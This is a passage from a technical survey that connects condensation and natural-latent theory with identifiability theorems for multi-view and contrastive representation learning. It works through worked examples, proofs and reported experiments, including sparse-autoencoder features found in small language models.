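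Giving subsets of observations their own latents only partly answers the subgroup objection. If we know which observations are of children, what children have in common gets its own latent, separate from what all humans share. But the subsets are fixed, so if any observation might turn out to be of a child, children's average height has to go in the latent for all of them, which is the general concept of a human.

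Eisenstat has since proposed looser conditions, called almost perfect condensation, under which a latent only has to be recoverable from a large enough part of its subset. In one example, the latents are the biases of many dice, and each observable is the sum of two rolls. A bias can be determined from enough of these sums, though not from any single one. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* finds that a low score is a stronger requirement than these conditions.

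### From condensations to natural latents and back

Results from March 2026 connect the two theories in both directions. Suppose every question takes at most ε bits more than the minimum. Then, for any subset B of the observables, all the latents that belong to two or more members of B together form a natural latent over B under weak redundancy, with no error above ε.

The redundancy half has a short proof. Leave out one observable and read about the rest of B. Every latent in the collection belongs to at least one remaining observable, so the reader looks it up. Let L be everything the reader looks up and X₋ᵢ the remaining observables. L determines X₋ᵢ, and its entropy is at most the cost, so

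H(L|X₋ᵢ) = H(L) − H(X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε.

The remaining observables therefore determine the whole collection to within ε bits. Mediation holds because the collection contains everything the observables in B share, and a low cost means that what is left over is nearly independent.

For the three boxes of donuts, this construction gives (S, F), the weak natural latent we found earlier. For all 36 points, it gives a 14-bit description of every group and cluster location.

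The latents that belong to every member of B satisfy strong redundancy, because each observable in B determines them to within ε bits. They also mediate if they contain nearly all the information that the members of B share, with little more shared within any smaller subset. The nine points in a cluster meet this condition, and their natural latent is the 5 bits that locate the cluster. Two points from different clusters in the same group also meet it, with the group's 3-bit location as their natural latent, but the 36 points together do not. A single condensation thus contains natural latents for many parts of the data and shows which parts have them.

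Conversely, any natural latent under strong redundancy gives a condensation. The construction attaches the latent to all the observables, stores each observable under its own name, and leaves the other latents constant. If each of the natural latent's errors is at most ε, answering any question takes at most 2ε bits more than the minimum, with one ε from mediation and the other from redundancy. For the field of tulips and sunflowers, this is the 5.64-bit scheme that records the species only once.

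Attaching a natural latent to every observable can change the errors of other latents if the attached latent satisfies only weak redundancy. The three parity bits together are an exact natural latent of this weak kind, but attaching all three to every observable raises the mediation error of using any one of them as the latent from 1 bit to 2.

### What two condensations share

The uniqueness theorem for natural latents has a counterpart for whole condensations. If two condensations of the same observables are both perfect, then for any subset A, Λ_A and the latents of all larger subsets containing A in one condensation together determine the corresponding collection in the other.

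The theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of the condensation theorem. If we turn two natural latents into condensations, each is the latent of the full set of observables. No larger subset exists, so the collection contains only that latent, and the condensation theorem implies that the two natural latents determine each other.

The theorem doesn't apply to Λ_A alone for smaller subsets, as the donut example shows. Alice might give the first two boxes the latent F, their flavour ratio. Bob might give them a bit that records whether "mostly chocolate" goes with "mostly big", which is the parity of F and S. Both systems are perfect, because anyone who reads about either box also reads S and can convert one bit into the other. But the two bits are independent, so although Alice and Bob agree on S, and on S together with the other bit, they don't agree on flavour as a separate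 concept. Condensation determines how much information each set of boxes shares, but not how to divide that information into features.

When the scores aren't perfect, information can leak into the latents of neighbouring subsets. Eisenstat's general theorem allows for this by comparing a latent in one system with a somewhat larger collection of latents in the other. The bound is useful only if both systems score well. For the parity bits, one system can store every bit separately while another makes X₃ depend on the other two, and neither scores well enough for the theorem to guarantee much.

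The theory also starts from observables that the agents already share. *Elementary Condensation* had to choose observables when it used the score to evaluate features from small language models. The experiment used 50,000 short passages and treated each position in a passage as an observable. It extracted features from a model's internal activations and attached each one to the positions it was correlated with. It then counted how many bits the features saved compared with storing each word, or piece of a word, separately.

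A sparse autoencoder, which learns features that are occasionally active, was the best method on the openings of children's stories. Its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis, which finds the broadest directions of variation, did better when the shared information was which of 50 words appeared at two positions. Four features that each split the 50 words into broad groups carry more information about which word appeared than four that each detect a single word.

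On random 12-token passages from the web, no method beat storing every token separately by more than about 0.1 bits. The post doesn't conclude from this that ordinary text has no shared concepts. Story openings tend to put the same kind of word at the same position, but a random passage can start anywhere in a sentence, so phrases or clauses might be better observables for such text. The experiment did not test whether two systems with good scores find the same concepts, which is the subject of the agreement theorem.

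## Two views of one scene: shared content in representation learning

Two photographs of the same scene share some information, such as which objects are present, and differ in other ways, such as the lighting. Machine-learning researchers train neural networks to extract the shared part without labels, and have proved theorems about when this succeeds. This literature calls the photographs views. They correspond to observables, and a network's output corresponds to a latent.

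The only training signal is that the two views belong together. In 1992 Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton trained two small networks on neighbouring patches of a stereo image. The patches had only the depth of the scene in common, and by rewarding the networks when their outputs agreed, they aimed to make them learn to compute depth. Researchers now often create the second view by cropping an image or distorting its colours, or they use existing pairs, such as images with captions.

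Two networks that always output 0 also agree, so every method needs a way to prevent this collapse. SimCLR, a contrastive method, pulls together the outputs for two versions of one image and pushes apart the outputs for different images. Other methods require each output to vary by some minimum amount. Karakasis and Saad explain why requirements on average variation aren't enough when the training set is finite and the networks are very flexible. With 1,000 images and two output numbers, the networks could send 997 images to zero and the other three to the corners of a triangle, identically for both views. The outputs would then agree and vary without reflecting anything in the images.

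### Alignment and entropy

The theorem that most later work builds on comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the variables behind an image into content C, which both views share, and style S, which may change:

X₁ = f(C, S), X₂ = f(C, S′).

A network g block-identifies the content if g(X₁) = h(C) for some invertible function h. The output then contains all the information about the content and nothing else, but it may mix the content variables. For example, if the content is an object's height and width, the network might output their sum and difference.

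The theorem assumes that f is smooth with a smooth inverse, so an image determines all its variables. It also assumes that the variables are continuous, with positive density almost everywhere. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and its new values must cover a neighbourhood of the old one. The style may depend on the content. The network has one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable, so the number of content variables must be known in advance.

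Under these assumptions, any smooth g that minimises

E‖g(X₁) − g(X₂)‖² − H(g(X₁))

block-identifies the content. The first term, called alignment, penalises disagreement between the views. H is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. For outputs between 0 and 1 it is never positive, and it equals 0 only if the outputs are uniformly distributed.

Suppose each picture shows a disc whose height and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The second picture has the same height and a new, independently drawn brightness. The table gives both terms for several possible outputs.

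| Output | Mean squared disagreement | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 0 |
| Height squared | 0 | −0.44 |
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0 |
| Average of height and brightness | 0.04 | −0.28 |
| Constant | 0 | −∞ |
| Distance from mid-height, doubled | 0 | 0 |

The proof starts from the fact that the loss can't be lower than 0. A network can reach 0 by extracting the content and rescaling it to a uniform distribution, so every other minimiser must also give both views in each pair the same output and have uniformly distributed outputs. If an output varied with some style variable, there would be a positive probability of that variable changing between views in the relevant range and giving them different outputs. The output therefore depends only on the content. The last step is to prove that a smooth function that turns the content into a uniform distribution must be invertible.

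The last row of the table shows why smoothness matters. Distance from mid-height reaches the minimum loss but doesn't distinguish the upper half from the lower. The function has a kink at mid-height, where a smooth function would have to flatten out before turning back, so its outputs would bunch together and not be uniform. The image experiments use piecewise linear networks, which can have such kinks, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

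### Tests on rendered scenes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. They used R², the share of the variance explained, to measure how well a second model could predict each variable from the network's output. For content, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00. For style, it was at most 0.07 when all the variables were independent, 0.37 when variables within each block were correlated, and 0.80 when the content also influenced the style. In that last case, the content alone would predict much of the style, so the 0.80 needn't mean that the output included style as well as content.

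They also rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under a coloured spotlight and against a coloured background. They trained networks on pairs of images that differed in various ways. The table shows accuracy for the kind of object (guessing gives 0.14) and R² for the other variables.

| Difference between the views | Kind of object | Object position | Background hue |
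|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Scene rendered again with new positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The kind of object is the same in both views in every row, so by the theorem the network should always encode it. But with small crops alone, the network encoded the background hue and nothing about the object. Adding colour distortion raised the accuracy to 1.00, so the crops do contain enough information to identify the object. Without the distortion, the background hue is a redund, but not the largest one.

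When the researchers changed the scene's variables directly and rendered it again, the network always encoded the kind of object. Edits to the finished image fit the theorem less well. For example, distorting the colours creates combinations that the renderer never produces, and rotating the image also moves the object. The theorem also assumes continuous variables, but the kind of object is discrete.

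### Captions and partial views

An image and its caption need different networks, and each has details that the other lacks. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to this case by giving each view its own function f and its own private variables, which are independent of everything else. In the paper's simulations, R² was at least 0.95 for content and 0.00 for the private variables.

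They then paired rendered scenes with generated captions. Each caption gave the object's shape, rough position and colour, but the colour word came from one of three randomly chosen palettes, so the exact hue in the image didn't determine it. The networks encoded shape and position well unless the output had fewer than three or four numbers, and they mostly discarded details found only in the image. But a classifier could still tell from the text network's output which of five kinds of phrasing the caption used, with 48–80% accuracy, although the image contains no information about phrasing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete.

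With more than two views, different subsets may share different things. A patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test each reveal part of the same state of health. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, use an example with six variables and four views:

| View | Variables it reveals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
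| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, while all four views share only 1 and 2. The theorem covers the shared block of each of the 11 subsets of at least two views, using only one network per view and switches that select which outputs belong to each block. Condensation similarly assigns latents to subsets of observables. If the six variables were discrete and independent, attaching each one to the views that reveal it would give a perfect condensation.

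Yao and colleagues also derive rules for combining blocks. If a method can identify two blocks, it can identify their intersection. The rule for the difference between two blocks requires that the difference be independent of the intersection.

But independence alone doesn't always determine the difference uniquely. Suppose the difference is a point in the plane that is independent of the content and equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. If we rotate the point by an angle that depends on the content, the new point is also independent of the content. Anyone who knows the content can convert one point into the other, so if every view that reveals the point also reveals the content, both descriptions fit the same views. The boxes of donuts had the same ambiguity. *DISCERN* (2026), on medical data, likewise separates what a group of views shares from what belongs to exactly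 that group. It also constructs a change of coordinates that leaves all the observed views the same.

In the experiments, separating individual variables was much harder than finding shared blocks. On simulated data, R² was close to 1 for content and close to 0 for independent style. But on two image datasets, the match between single outputs and single variables scored only 0.42 and 0.30 out of 1. A competing method based on reconstructing the images scored 0.11 and 0.09.

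Results from 2026 loosen the requirements on the data. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) covers training sets in which types of data occur only in pairs, such as images with text and images with sound but never all three. The shared block is still identifiable up to an invertible map, which is enough for matching and retrieval, but separating its variables requires further assumptions. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) does not aim to recover every variable. It requires only that variables influencing two groups of observables not be functions of those influencing only one. *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (2026) applies block identifiability to the nodes of a graph.

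### When content is a natural latent

Because each view determines the variables that generated it, the content satisfies redundancy exactly. In the 2021 theorem, it is also the largest redund, at least among smooth ones. The proof that outputs can't depend on style is a continuous version of the search for groups. From one image, we can move to any image it can be paired with, and repeated small changes of style eventually reach every image with the same content. The content is therefore the Gács–Körner part, the largest variable that can be determined from either view alone.

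Mediation also requires the two views' styles to be independent given the content, which the 2021 theorem doesn't assume. Von Kügelgen and colleagues state that the views in their setting aren't independent given the content. In most of their simulations, each style variable had a one in four chance of keeping the same value from one view to the other.

Suppose the brightness in the pictures of a disc has 16 equally likely levels, and the second picture keeps the first picture's level with probability 1/4 and otherwise has a random one. Any two levels can occur together, so the height is still the largest redund, but its mediation error is 0.38 bits. With 1,024 levels the error is 1.7 bits, and for a continuous brightness it is infinite, because a repeated value matches to every decimal place. The largest redund therefore doesn't mediate, so the pictures have no exact natural latent.

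The same problem can occur with partial views. In the example with six variables, views 1 and 2 each have one variable that the other lacks. If these two variables are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 given the shared block, the block has a mediation error of 0.74 bits.

Other theorems do assume mediation. In a model by Qi Lyu and colleagues, the content and the two private parts are independent of one another. Karakasis and Nicholas Sidiropoulos assume only that the private parts are independent given the content, and they don't require a view to determine its private part. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) allows shared variables to influence private ones but rules out causal links between the private variables of different kinds of data. When each view determines the content and the private parts are independent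 given the content, the content is an exact natural latent.

For such models, Karakasis and Saad prove that if all the views agree on a variable and are independent given it, then that variable is an invertible function of the content. This is the uniqueness theorem for natural latents, with essentially the same proof. They note that the content satisfies both the Gács–Körner and Wyner conditions, but that both common informations are infinite when the content is continuous, so neither quantity can identify it.

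The training objectives don't enforce mediation even in these papers. They reward agreement between the two views, and the papers only assume independence in how the data were generated. Minimizing the 2021 objective therefore gives the Gács–Körner part, and whether that part is also a natural latent depends on the data.

Trained networks can also encode more than this part. When Daunhawer and colleagues gave networks spare outputs, the networks also encoded the object's colour, which the image and caption shared only imperfectly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that spare outputs encode style because this raises the output's entropy. Adding such information moves the output away from exact redundancy and may bring it closer to mediation, since a complete copy of one view is always a mediator. The size of the output therefore affects which of the two errors is larger.

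### Learning the common part directly

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, estimate the common information itself. An autoencoder compresses data into a short code and then reconstructs the data from the code. Theirs has a common code, which either view can supply, and a unique code for each view. The loss is

reconstruction error + λ D(q₁‖q₂) + β_c R_c + β_u R_u.

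Here q₁ and q₂ are the distributions of the common code given each view. R_c and R_u measure how much information the common and unique codes carry, using the KL divergence of their distributions from a fixed normal distribution. Since β_u is larger than β_c, the objective penalizes shared information less in the common code than in the unique codes. During training, the decoder receives the common code from one of the two views at random, which discourages the networks from encoding details private to one view there.

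If q₁ = q₂ for every pair of views that can occur, the common code satisfies stochastic redundancy with no error, so it can't carry more than the Gács–Körner common information. Allowing noise makes training easier without changing this limit in the exact case.

Kleinman and colleagues tested the method on pairs of rendered images that shared an object's size, shape and viewing angle. The colours of the floor, wall and object were independent in the two images. With 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles, the common information is log₂ 480 = 8.91 bits.

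| Variable | Entropy | In the common code | In the unique code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Each colour | 3.32 | About 0 | 3.31 |

All values are in bits. The last two columns show a clean separation. The common code contains at least 8.54 bits about the three shared variables, but this estimate uses the true values of those variables, which wouldn't be available for ordinary photographs. The estimate that doesn't need them, R_c, was 15.0 bits. This is far above the true common information, and Kleinman and colleagues acknowledge that R_c is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

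They also prove that sufficiently flexible networks recover the common part, but the proof sets β_c = 0 and β_u < 1, while the experiments used β_c = 0.1 and β_u = 10. Because the unshared colours were independent, the shared variables were an exact natural latent, so the test couldn't show what the method does when the largest redund fails to mediate.

In another test, the views were two handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated by a random angle. The common code represented the class and the unique codes represented the rotation. A contrastive network kept the class but discarded the rotation, which a later task might need. In short animations, the estimated common information between two frames generally fell as the frames got further apart, like the information in the slow Markov chain.

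Karakasis and Sidiropoulos use reconstruction differently. Their ideal objective requires the networks' outputs for all views to agree exactly and, subject to that, to reconstruct the views as well as possible. In practice they penalise disagreement and reconstruct each view from the other views' outputs. Details private to one view don't help reconstruct the others, so encoding them doesn't reduce the loss.

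Their theorem also requires that the average appearance of the views, taken together, determine the content. If some part of the content affected only the variability of the images and not their average, a network could minimise squared error without encoding that part. When this condition also holds, the objective recovers the content up to an invertible map.

### Noise, finite samples and other agents

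Most examples of natural latents are small enough to calculate by hand, whereas all these methods can be applied to images whose joint distribution nobody could write down. But the theorems about them assume unlimited data and the best possible loss. Karakasis and Saad say that neither Lyu's work nor Karakasis and Sidiropoulos's shows that networks trained on finite samples approach the true content, and that the closest result they know of is Lyu's bound on how much the learned output depends on the private part.

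The theorems also require the views to match exactly in content. If two instruments measure the same quantity with a little independent noise, they have no exact redund, and the theorems don't apply. The theory of approximate natural latents covers such a pair, as in the earlier example of two normally distributed observables. Daunhawer and colleagues suggest studying identifiability when views share factors only imperfectly.

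R² is a poor substitute for errors measured in bits. An R² of 0.99 for a normally distributed content variable means that the output carries at least ½ log₂ 100 = 3.3 bits about that variable, and an R² of 0.95 means at least 2.2 bits. These figures put no upper limit on how much content the output leaves out or how much style it includes. Yao and colleagues also warn that R² can be high for a style variable simply because that variable depends on the content. R² also doesn't measure the mediation error, which is how dependent the views remain given the output.

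The guarantees for other agents differ too. If Alice and Bob both minimise the 2021 objective on the same kinds of pairs, each learns an invertible function of the content, so they can translate between their outputs. As with latent class models, this requires Bob to use a particular kind of model. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't restrict Bob's method, but his latent has to mediate. The content is a redund, so any latent that mediates determines it, even if the content itself doesn't mediate. The identifiability theorems have no counterpart to the converse, that Alice can be sure of finding her mediator in Bob's model only if it is a natural latent.

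They also depend on strong redundancy, since each view must reveal the content on its own. Karakasis and Saad know of no identifiability theory or algorithm for content that several views determine together but no single view determines. One example is the biases of dice that show up only in sums of rolls. Wentworth and Lorell's weak redundancy covers those cases in which any one view can be missing, but it doesn't come with a way to train a network on images.
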